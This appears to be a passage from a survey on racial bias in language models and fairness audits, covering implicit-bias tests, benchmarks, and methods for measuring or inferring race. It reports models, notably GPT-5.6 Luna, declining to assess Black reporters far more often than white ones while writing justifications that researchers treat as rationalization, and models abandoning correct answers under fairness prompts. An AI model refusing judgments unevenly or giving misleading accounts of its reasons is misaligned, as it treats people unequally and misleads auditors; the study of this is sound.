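Researchers can test a model for bias explicitly, by asking whether it agrees with a stereotype, or implicitly, by checking whether the stereotype appears in a task that doesn't ask for an opinion. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarizes research by Bai and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard explicit benchmarks but significant bias on implicit tests. The implicit bias was strongest for race, and larger models often showed more of it than smaller ones.

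In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training to find out what the training contributes. They wrote 9,232 prompts, matching implicit and explicit versions for length and wording. An implicit prompt gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells it to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The explicit version asks how strongly the model agrees that one color word is more related to the grenade and the other to the walkman. Other prompts use pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for innocence and guilt.

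The table shows how often the model linked "black" with the bad word.

| Prompts | Before alignment training | After alignment training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

A developer who ran only the explicit test would have reported a large improvement, even though the same training moved the model much further from an even split on the implicit test.

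### "Black" as a race and as a color

One objection is that "black" and "white" are also colors. A model might match "black" with "revolver" because many guns are black, or with "guilty" because English speakers have long used black for wickedness and white for innocence.

Sun and colleagues also tested two variations. When they told the model to consider the words purely as colors, it matched "black" with the bad word 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as before. When they replaced the words with typically Black and typically white first names, such as DeShawn and Jake, it matched the Black name with the bad word only 38.5 percent of the time. Because that is below 50 percent, the model gave the bad word to the white name more often, assuming it answered every prompt.

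Both results support the objection. A model that seemed strongly biased against "black" showed no such bias against people with typically Black names, so the 91.4 percent figure is weak evidence that alignment training made it more prejudiced against Black people. Sun and colleagues defend their measure by counting an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. This is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but it can't show what the model associates with Black people.

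More generally, implicit tests are hard to interpret. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an increasingly common view in psychology that these tests measure which concepts often occur together in ordinary language. A model could learn those patterns without holding anything like an attitude. An employer who uses the model still has reason to worry, because the patterns can affect the model's decisions.

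The dialect tests described earlier avoid the confusion with colors because they use grammar rather than color words. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from earlier research than Sun and colleagues do from their own. It concludes that alignment training reduces overt bias but does not appear to affect covert bias. On that account, better scores on tests of explicit bias make the remaining covert bias easier to overlook.

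### Making a model register race

Sun and colleagues also examined how a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, represents the two words internally. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through a series of layers. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into another and observe how the output changes. Here they copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question that asks whether a placeholder word refers to race or color. They then calculated a race-blind score:

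score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

If the copied activations make the answer "color" 12 percentage points more likely and "race" 7 points less likely, the score is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. A positive score means the model had represented the words more as colors than as races, and a negative score means the reverse.

The aligned model scored 0.188 on the implicit prompts, almost the same as the 0.189 it scored when the prompt said the words were colors. It scored −0.345 when the prompt used names. The model without alignment training scored −0.022 on the implicit prompts, so it barely favored either meaning. Sun and colleagues infer that alignment training made the model fail to represent race when the context was ambiguous. They suggest that a model has to represent race before its safety training can limit biased answers.

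To test this, they inserted activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts. The rate at which the aligned 8B model matched "black" with the bad word fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent overall, and from 90 to 57.5 percent for weapons alone. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32. In a separate experiment, they trained the model further on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race, and the overall rate fell to 42.4 percent.

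These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the model matched "black" with "grenade" because it read "black" as a color. In that case, getting it to read the word as a race would weaken the match even if no safety mechanism existed. The extra training is even harder to interpret because its examples included statements about discrimination at work, which could have made the model more cautious as well as teaching it what the word meant. The smaller model also lacks the contrast that the mechanism is supposed to explain, since it gave biased answers to 61.1 percent of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1 percent for the 70B model.

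The experiments count against the assumption that a model is safest when it doesn't register race. When Sun and colleagues applied the extra training only to the early layers, biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 61.1 to 11.5 percent, while cases where the model gave no definite answer rose slightly, from 0.7 to 3.7 percent. When they trained all the layers, the model gave no definite answer in 16.8 percent of cases, so part of any apparent reduction in bias may come from the model failing to answer.

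### Reports that a model discards

Failing to answer can be a form of unequal treatment. Suppose a model has to judge how credible a Black witness's report is. It can follow a rule against using race by ignoring the description of the witness, or by ignoring the report. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured how often models ignore the report. The term "invisibilization" comes from Latin American writing about how societies left Afro-descendant and Indigenous people out of the categories they used to count their populations.

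The researchers used a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with the same proportion of blue chips. The model estimates which urn somebody has chosen. It sees one chip from that urn, and then another participant reports the color of a second chip. The model also rates this participant's reliability from 0 to 1. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the researchers didn't tell the models this.

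One can calculate exactly how much a report in this game should change the probability of each urn. Suppose that 70 percent of the chips in the red urn and 30 percent of those in the blue urn are red, and that the two urns are equally likely before the report. If the reporter is right 80 percent of the time, the chance of hearing "red" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent with the red urn and 38 percent with the blue one. The report therefore raises the probability of the red urn from 50 to 62 percent. If the reporter is right only half the time, "red" is equally likely with either urn and the probability stays at 50 percent. A model that states a reliability of exactly 0.5 therefore disregards the report, which Arnold and colleagues count as declining to assess the reporter.

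Only the description of the reporter varied; the urns, chips and reports stayed the same. The 22 descriptions included "another participant", a left-handed participant, a French participant and a Black male professor. Each was run 30 times in each of ten configurations (a model at a particular level of reasoning effort), for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. Very few answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that declining is a separate decision and not just extreme distrust.

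Let π be the share of sessions in which a model declines, and d the average reliability it states in the others. Its average over all sessions is

(1 − π)d + π × ½ = d − π(d − ½)

Arnold and colleagues call the amount subtracted, Δ = π(d − ½), the invisibilization deficit. The deficit was most unequal for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort.

| | Black reporters | White reporters |
|---|---|---|
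| Sessions | 150 | 150 |
| Declined | 69 (46%) | 13 (9%) |
| Average reliability when assessed (d) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Deficit (Δ) | 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.16 | 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.03 |
| Average reliability over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Auditors often leave refusals out of their analysis. An auditor who did so here would compare 0.85 with 0.81 and conclude that Luna slightly favors Black reporters, but including the declined sessions reverses the finding. An auditor who takes a refusal to judge as proof of impartiality, and so doesn't count refusals by race, skips a check that would have changed the result. This meets the test proposed earlier for when a frame becomes a barrier to research.

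Even the average reliability over all sessions can hide a racial difference. Luna declined to assess the Black male professor 27 percent of the time and the white male professor 10 percent, yet both averaged 0.77 because Luna rated the Black professor as more reliable when it did assess him. An auditor has to report the share of declined cases separately to show this difference.

Luna had no information about any reporter's honesty, yet it usually assessed the white reporters. The lack of information, which many of the models' written justifications cite, therefore doesn't explain the difference in how it treated Black reporters. The prompt also stated that 0.5 meant "no information", which might have made Luna more likely to give that number. When Arnold and colleagues removed that definition, Luna declined less often overall, but the gap remained, at 27 percent for Black reporters and 3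 percent for white ones.

### Differences between models

Luna's results are atypical. The table lists nine of the ten configurations and each model's reasoning effort. The last column shows how much more reliability Black reporters lost through declined sessions than white reporters did.

| Configuration | Declined, Black reporters | Declined, white reporters | Extra loss for Black reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
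| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | −0.057 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | −0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.032 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Terra, OpenAI's larger model, declined white reporters more often than Black reporters. Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions, and it rated Black reporters 0.03 to 0.05 higher than white ones. Arnold and colleagues found no significant racial difference in declines for Haiku or Sonnet in the main comparison, though Haiku discarded about three quarters of the reports from both Black and white reporters. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, gave no answer when a safety filter blocked the prompt, which happened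 in 66 percent of the sessions with Black reporters and 41 percent of those with white reporters.

All of these models are aligned, so alignment training doesn't necessarily produce Luna's pattern. Arnold and colleagues also can't show that it caused the pattern in Luna because, unlike Sun and colleagues, they had no versions of the models from before that training. They infer the cause partly from the models' justifications. Luna wrote that it did not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, and then gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant, and gave them 0.9. But models attached the same reasons to very different numbers, so Arnold and colleagues themselves treat the justifications as a kind of rationalization.

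This also weakens their claim that the models respond to particular words rather than to groups. Luna mentioned identity in 65 percent of its justifications for declining a "Black" participant. It declined "Indigenous" participants more often, in 67 percent of sessions, but mentioned identity in only 3 percent of those justifications. In 2,760 sessions in Spanish, OpenAI's models never mentioned identity when they declined someone described as *negro*, but did so in 70 percent of declines when the word was *afrodescendiente*. These contrasts are in what the models wrote, and decline rates would be better evidence. Some declines also had nothing to do with protected groups, since describing a reporter as tall or left-handed made models decline more often than they did with an undescribed participant.

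More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning lowers implicit bias in some cases. When the researchers raised reasoning effort in the urn game, the gap between Luna's decline rates grew from 21 to 37 percentage points, while Terra's smaller gap in the other direction shrank.

### Instructions and verified records

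A company that discovered Luna's problem would probably try to fix it with an instruction, and Arnold and colleagues tested two. With Luna at low effort, they first warned it that the participant's reports were not always accurate. When it assessed reporters, it trusted them only slightly less than before but declined far more of them. The rate rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 percent for white reporters, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 percentage points. They then told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant and assess everyone the same way. It declined 63 to 93 percent of each group, including participants with no description.

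A change to the game worked better. The same reporter now made twelve reports in a row, and the researchers scored the model's stated reliability each time:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. A model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.75 in every round. A model that always outputs 0.8 scores 0.96 after a true report and 0.36 after a false one. If 80 percent of the reports are true, it averages 0.84, so the rule gives an accurate estimate a higher score than a refusal to judge.

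Scoring alone often made things worse. When the researchers announced the scoring rule but never revealed whether the reports were true, Luna at low effort declined 97 to 100 percent of reporters in the first round and kept its estimate at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. This may have been caution, since 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75 and the model couldn't learn whether a bolder estimate would do better. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, Opus didn't change, and only Haiku declined fewer than before.

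The results improved once the models could see, after each round, whether the report had been true. Luna's average reliability rating for reporters rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and it trusted Black and white reporters with identical records almost equally throughout. Opus initially rated the Black reporter 0.90 and the white reporter 0.82, but the ratings converged as evidence accumulated. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested.

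This remedy needs repeated reports from the same person and a way to verify them. A model that screens job applicants usually evaluates each applicant only once, and in the first round of this version Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined 80 to 100 percent of all reporters. A moderator or a hospital may also never learn who was telling the truth. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the evidence itself may be biased, as it would be if a model learned whom to trust from arrest records.

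### When a model should treat groups differently

In the cases discussed so far, a fair model would have given the same answer whatever the person's race, but sometimes giving the same answer for every group is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, mention the image generator in Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Nazis, and Claude's statement that the US military has the same fitness requirements for men and women. Citing Bonilla-Silva, they argue that fairness research has adopted a form of racial color-blindness by treating every distinction between groups as unfair. They classify 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models as based on that assumption.

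They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews (it may). The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

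Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions for which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness measures how well the model avoids distinguishing between groups when it shouldn't. If a model picks the correct group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly favors one group in 200 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness, although it could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

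Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Prompts that asked models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. This is stronger evidence that an instruction to be fair can hide a disparity than the word associations are, because the answers can be checked against official statistics. Wang and colleagues combined questions about race, sex, religion and other traits in their scores, so their results do not show how large the effect is for race.

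The benchmarks about values are more open to dispute. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither group among management analysts. The "correct" answer is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would answer "neither", and the benchmark would count this as a failure to recognize a difference, even if that person knows that Black Americans are underrepresented in the job. Wang and colleagues accept that people can reject the values behind these questions. They recommend choosing the benchmarks that suit a particular use and advise against averaging the scores from all eight.

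### Newer tests of difference awareness

Later work suggests that the scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models questions from the same benchmarks in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. On the affirmative action questions, Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. Format typically accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in a model's score on a benchmark.

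That percentage compares the effect of format with random variation between repeated runs of one model, so it doesn't mean that format matters more than the choice of model. Some differences between models hold across formats. On questions about which stereotype would be more harmful to assume, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.14 and 0.40 depending on the format, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in every format, scoring between 0.51 and 0.64. Tang and colleagues propose a different test, in which two copies of a model discuss a question and researchers record whether one changes its answer more readily when it knows the other's assigned race or sex. In 8 million such conversations, they found patterns for each model that held across benchmarks.

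Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer an explanation for the low scores. They think models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Their results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the affirmative action questions show how far an instruction can push a model. Luna's difference awareness was 77 percent when it answered directly. When they asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes, this fell to 5 percent. Luna then got essentially all of the equal-treatment questions right, apparently because it gave that answer almost every time. (Simply repeating the question seems to have lowered difference awareness only to 63 percent, though the paper's tables disagree about which follow-up produced that figure.)

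In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the model first decides whether group membership matters in the situation and then answers the question. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. But with this remedy, Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97 percent of the affirmative action questions, when it actually mattered in half of them. Its difference awareness rose to 90 percent, while its accuracy over all the questions fell from 60 to 52 percent, hardly better than if it had always favored the underrepresented group.

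Luna treated groups alike on almost every question under one prompt and distinguished between them on almost every question under the other. These results don't support the view that it could already tell when group differences mattered, at least for these questions. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision for the first step, Luna's accuracy rose to 86 percent, so it could usually answer correctly once it was told whether to distinguish between groups.

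## Measuring race and racism

ProPublica got defendants' race from a sheriff's office, pymetrics asked applicants to report their own, and researchers who tested language models used names or dialect to indicate race. All of them compared "Black" and "white" results, although they had measured different things. Some proposed remedies therefore start with how researchers define and record race.

### Race as a fixed attribute

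In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Alex Hanna, Emily Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, although governments and other institutions created the categories and keep changing them. Through 1950, US census takers recorded race by looking at people. In 1960 people began to report their own, so someone's recorded race could change between the two censuses even if the person hadn't changed. Hanna and her coauthors want researchers to pay more attention to operationalization, the step that turns a concept such as race into something they can record and count.

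Hanna and colleagues also think that treating race as an attribute hides structural causes. Suppose an insurer finds more asthma among its Black patients. If its records contain race but nothing about housing, an analyst will tend to look for an explanation in the patients, such as their genes or habits. If the records also showed that patients lived in damp apartments, the analyst would look at the landlords. Hanna and colleagues want fairness researchers to study the effects of racism rather than the effects of race, a shift some health researchers have already made. They cite the "dirty data" study of predictive policing as an example because it examined how police departments had behaved.

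The insurer would still need to record race to notice the gap, and Hanna and colleagues accept that researchers have to measure race to find disparities. Their criticism applies to an analyst who finds the gap and never asks about the apartments, though using racial categories doesn't prevent anyone from asking.

### Five dimensions of race

Hanna and colleagues adapt a list of dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth. Each suits the study of different outcomes.

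| Dimension | What it records | Usual measurement | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people describe themselves | An open question | Voting, social networks, choice of neighborhood |
| Self-classification | The box people tick | A question with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | The race others take someone to be | An interviewer's judgment, at first sight or after talking | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
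| Reflected race | The race people think others see in them | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | An interviewer's judgment or a physical measurement | The same as for observed race |

Whether a hiring tool passes an audit can depend on how the auditor measures race. Suppose 500 people apply for a job by video, and a program trained on recruiters' past choices decides who advances. The auditor has the applicants' forms and also asks independent viewers what race each applicant appears to be.

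| Box ticked | How viewers see the applicant | Applicants | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 80 | 30 |
| Black | Not Black | 20 | 10 |
| Another box | Black | 40 | 15 |
| Another box | Not Black | 360 | 180 |

When race is measured by self-classification, the program advances 40 of 100 Black applicants (40 percent) and 195 of 400 others (49 percent). The ratio is 0.82, so the program passes the four-fifths rule. When race is measured by how observers classify the same applicants, the program advances 45 of 120 Black applicants (37.5 percent) and 190 of 380 others (50 percent). The ratio is then 0.75, so the program fails. Self-classification understates the gap because the program responds to how applicants look.

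The 40 applicants in the third row might be Afro-Latinos who ticked "Hispanic". Mickel points out that darker-skinned Latinos in the United States experience anti-Black discrimination, and that a single Latino category hides it. US data also usually count people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, so an auditor can't tell whether a model performs badly for them.

Observed race isn't always the better measure. Nobody sees applicants as they play pymetrics' games, so any racial gap in their scores probably comes from their earlier experiences, and self-identified race may be the best available guide to those. An auditor of a program that screens cover letters would want to know what race a reader would infer from the surname and grammar. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible.

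Observed race also depends on the observer. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) cite research that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's self-reported race when lender and applicant belong to different racial groups. They also cite evidence that highway patrol officers may misreport drivers' race to hide bias. Auditors should therefore not get data on observed race from the people they are investigating.

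The outcome being studied may also affect how people classify their own race. Hanna and colleagues cite findings by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner that people who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" themselves in later surveys, although other researchers attribute this to measurement error. If the finding is right, an auditor who asks defendants their race only after their release will overstate the link between race and imprisonment.

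Mickel also warns about moving racial categories between countries. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people, who would not usually count as Black in the United States, so an American company that bought an Australian dataset might test its product on the wrong people. Mickel proposes a documentation form called CIRCSheets, on which developers explain why they chose their categories and how they assigned people to them. The company would learn of the problem from the form, but would still have to find the right people to test.

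### Skin tone in Gender Shades

The best-known audit based on phenotype is Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of programs that classify faces by gender. They considered racial labels too unstable, so they sorted the faces by skin type using dermatology's Fitzpatrick scale. This method suits programs that receive only an image.

Measuring skin tone also avoids an error that racial labels can cause. Two companies could test the same program on Black faces and get very different results because their test sets contain different mixes of skin tones. Suppose the program fails on 30 percent of darker faces and 5 percent of lighter ones. If 20 percent of the Black people in a test set have darker skin, the error rate for Black people will be 10 percent. If 80 percent do, it will be 25 percent.

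Skin tone is still a poor substitute for race in other settings. A lender that never sees its applicants can't react to their skin. Even with photographs, an audit by skin tone will miss failures that depend on hair or face shape, and Mickel notes that in Latin America such features also affect who counts as Black. Researchers could measure the face too, as IBM did for one dataset, but Hanna and colleagues urge caution because people used physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces, to support scientific racism. They also observe that Buolamwini and her colleagues did not rethink gender categories as they did race.

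### Categories learned from segregation

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but that using racial categories, even to correct inequality, reinforces a classification whose purpose was to rank people. They propose letting an algorithm find the groups that society has separated and using those groups in place of race.

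One method starts with characteristics that affect how people assign race, such as appearance, social class and national origin. The algorithm adds up these characteristics for each neighborhood and finds the combination that varies most between neighborhoods (the first principal component). It then scores each person on that combination and divides people at a threshold.

Suppose a town has four neighborhoods, and 10 percent of the residents of each were born abroad.

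| Neighborhood | Darker skin | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |

The first principal component weights skin color and income in the ratio 7 to 3 and gives birthplace no weight, because birthplace doesn't vary between neighborhoods. It captures 98 percent of the variation. A poor resident with darker skin scores 10, a better-off resident with darker skin scores 7, a poor resident with lighter skin scores 3 and everyone else scores 0. A threshold of 5 puts everyone with darker skin in one group and everyone with lighter skin in the other. A developer could then require equal error rates for the two groups. In a town divided by income or birthplace, the same method would produce different groups.

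Hanna and colleagues like that this measure fits a particular inequality, but they reject the proposal for three reasons. People classify each other by race, so replacing race with something similar avoids measuring a real social fact. Housing segregation may be the wrong basis for studying courts or employers. And people will interpret race-like groups as race anyway, as customers of ancestry tests do despite geneticists' warnings.

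The example supports their second objection. With a threshold of 8, the algorithm would put better-off residents with darker skin in the same group as everyone with lighter skin. An employer could reject all the better-off residents with darker skin because of their race, and an audit based on these groups might not detect it. The method also requires sensitive information, possibly including photographs. Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested it. They suggest comparing the learned groups with people's reported race, and say a mismatch might reveal discrimination that the law doesn't recognize. Looking for such discrimination seems a better use for the method than replacing racial categories.

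### Whether race can be a cause

Auditors often want to know whether an applicant's race caused a rejection. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that only something an experimenter could in principle change can be a cause. By this rule, race can't be a cause, because nobody can assign a race to a job applicant. Other scholars, including Judea Pearl, reply that things people can't manipulate can still be causes, just as the moon causes tides.

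A popular compromise is to change what the decision maker perceives. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) recommends studying perceptions of traits such as race or sex instead of the traits themselves. In a typical audit, researchers send employers the same résumé under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and count the replies.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status, some of which researchers can change. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or study differences within a racial group, such as those between Black applicants who speak different dialects. Törnberg's results for language models, described earlier, show why it helps to study these elements separately. The models rated people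 with typically Black names slightly more hireable but strongly penalized African American English, so an auditor who treated either result as the effect of race would have been wrong about the other.

In *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2014) endorses the approach but suspects that such studies manipulate the conditions under which people understand race rather than race itself.

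In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that even the perception of race can't be varied alone. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. The movements are identical, but some viewers see a witch casting a spell and others see a woman talking to herself. Similarly, typically Black names lead employers to form beliefs about class and criminal records, so an employer may read the same résumé differently depending on the name.

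Suppose employers call back 12 percent of applicants with white names and 8 percent of those with Black names. Researchers then add a line to every résumé that shows a middle-class background, and the rates become 12 and 10 percent. One researcher may say the effect of race is two percentage points, because the other two came from assumptions about class. Another may say it is four, because assuming that a Black applicant is poor is part of what it means to perceive her as Black. They can't settle this disagreement with the data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that researchers who remove the influence of class often apply an unstated moral view about which applicants deserve equal treatment. They ask researchers to state and defend that view, along with their account of what race is. Choosing a "resolving" variable, discussed earlier, requires a similar moral judgment.

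A defender of name audits can reply that the four-point gap is a sound measure of something important, whatever one calls it. The résumés had the same contents, and applicants with Black names got fewer calls. If an employer rejected Lakisha because he assumed she was poor, she still lost the interview because of her name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that experiments on discrimination are impossible, and Kohler-Hausmann has accepted that audits can sometimes support an ethical judgment. Their objection is stronger against statistical studies of real decisions, in which researchers adjust for income, criminal record and whatever else they have data on, then call the remaining gap the effect of race.

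This criticism applies even more strongly to a careless test of an algorithm. In the earlier example of a town divided by a river, the lender's model received an address but not race. It scored Black applicants lower on average because more of them lived in the south. An auditor who changed only the race on an application would find no effect, but changing the address would reveal the problem.

*Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that researchers can reasonably decline to take a side in the dispute over whether race is a cause, because race often fails to meet the conditions for inferring that something is one. An auditor loses little by doing this, because a finding such as "Changing the name reduced callbacks by four percentage points" is still clear, and a company can act on it.

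### Inferring race from names and addresses

Most of these proposals depend on records of race, which often don't exist in American lending. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, outside mortgages, generally also bars them from asking about it. Regulators therefore inferred borrowers' race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

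The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each race, it multiplies two numbers:

P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The method then divides each product by the sum of the products for all races. Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that a neighborhood contains 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are proportional to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black residents and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white residents, so a resident with that surname has a 67 percent chance of being Black. If the neighborhood's two numbers were reversed, the chance would be 18 percent, and an auditor who assigns everyone to the most likely group would record every Black resident with that surname as white.

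Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Their test covered 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Their figures imply that it labeled 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white. Among Black and white voters, 77 percent of those it labeled Black were Black, and 11 percent of those it labeled white were also Black.

Mixing the groups in this way normally shrinks a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. With the North Carolina error rates, the approval rate would be 67.8 percent for people labeled white and 54.6 percent for people labeled Black. The true gap of 20 points would appear as 13.2, because

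measured gap = true gap × (0.77 − 0.11)

An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap of 13.2 points by 0.66 to recover the true gap of 20 points. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* proposes a correction for expected errors in audits of online advertising, where uncorrected errors cause auditors to miss real disparities.

The simple correction works only if the people whom the method mislabels are typical of their group, and often they aren't. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters. If the mislabeled voters had been typical of their groups, the errors would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with inferred race was $3.42. The method uses location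 to guess race, and location also affects premiums, so its errors were related to premiums. After they adjusted for age, sex and local economic conditions, using inferred race still overstated the gap, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

BISG can also understate racial disparities. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found that it did so by 43 percent in small-business loan approvals, and that its errors were related to socioeconomic conditions. Using applicants' self-reported race in regulation instead would increase lending to Black borrowers but also shift lending toward affluent areas.

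The nonprofit Upturn took part in a more encouraging test. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used the self-reported race of Uber users who had agreed to share it for research. According to Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, the study found that inferred race reliably showed which group fared worse.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez did not find the same in 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses. They used seven methods to estimate racial gaps in the use of online "fintech" lenders, then compared the estimates with gaps based on the owners' own answers. One method overstated the gap between Hispanic and white owners by more than 40 percent, and another understated it by about 30 percent. Some methods reversed the direction of a gap, but the reversals described in the paper are between Black and Hispanic owners or between Hispanic and Asian owners. The Uber result may therefore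 still be a fair guide to comparisons with white people.

The six methods that assign a race to individuals also all undercounted Black owners. NamePrism, which more than 170 papers have cited, estimated that Black owners were 3 percent of borrowers when the true figure was 24 percent. No method was best for every purpose. BIRDiE, which estimates gaps without labeling individuals, came close to the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic owners but was less accurate for gaps involving Asian owners, likely because Asian surnames carry information about national origin, which is related to economic outcomes.

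A regulator who infers a large gap therefore has a reason to investigate but should not use it to calculate compensation. Better data come from a sample of applicants who report their own race, or from linking to records that already contain it. Researchers have linked bank accounts to voter files and credit scores to mortgage applications, though privacy law and cost often prevent such links.

### The risks of collecting race data

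Self-reports of race are usually the most accurate, but many people decline to give them. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve compare self-reports with labels chosen by paid workers and with statistical inference. Both alternatives can supply the missing data with some loss of accuracy, and neither requires the person's knowledge or consent.

Information about race can also help people discriminate. Facebook once sorted American users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with. ProPublica found that advertisers could use this feature to keep minorities from seeing housing advertisements. Facebook withdrew the feature, but Benthall and Haynes report that other researchers found advertisers could still discriminate without it.

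Andrus and Villeneuve also describe risks to whole groups. Collecting data for fairness can extend surveillance, and it can let a company decide what counts as unfair treatment of people it never consulted. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* says practitioners most often mention the risk of forcing people into categories that don't match their lives. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organization, considers handling data responsibly as important as choosing how to measure (CDT, 2024).

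Refusing to collect racial data carries risks too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many local and state records omitted race although the federal health agency had asked for it, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the virus. Companies also have a selfish reason not to collect the data, since they may be sued if they discover discrimination and have no plan to fix it. Privacy is therefore a convenient excuse, even where the concern is real. A company that cites privacy could let an independent auditor hold the racial data and report only the results for each group.

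### Practice in 2025 and 2026

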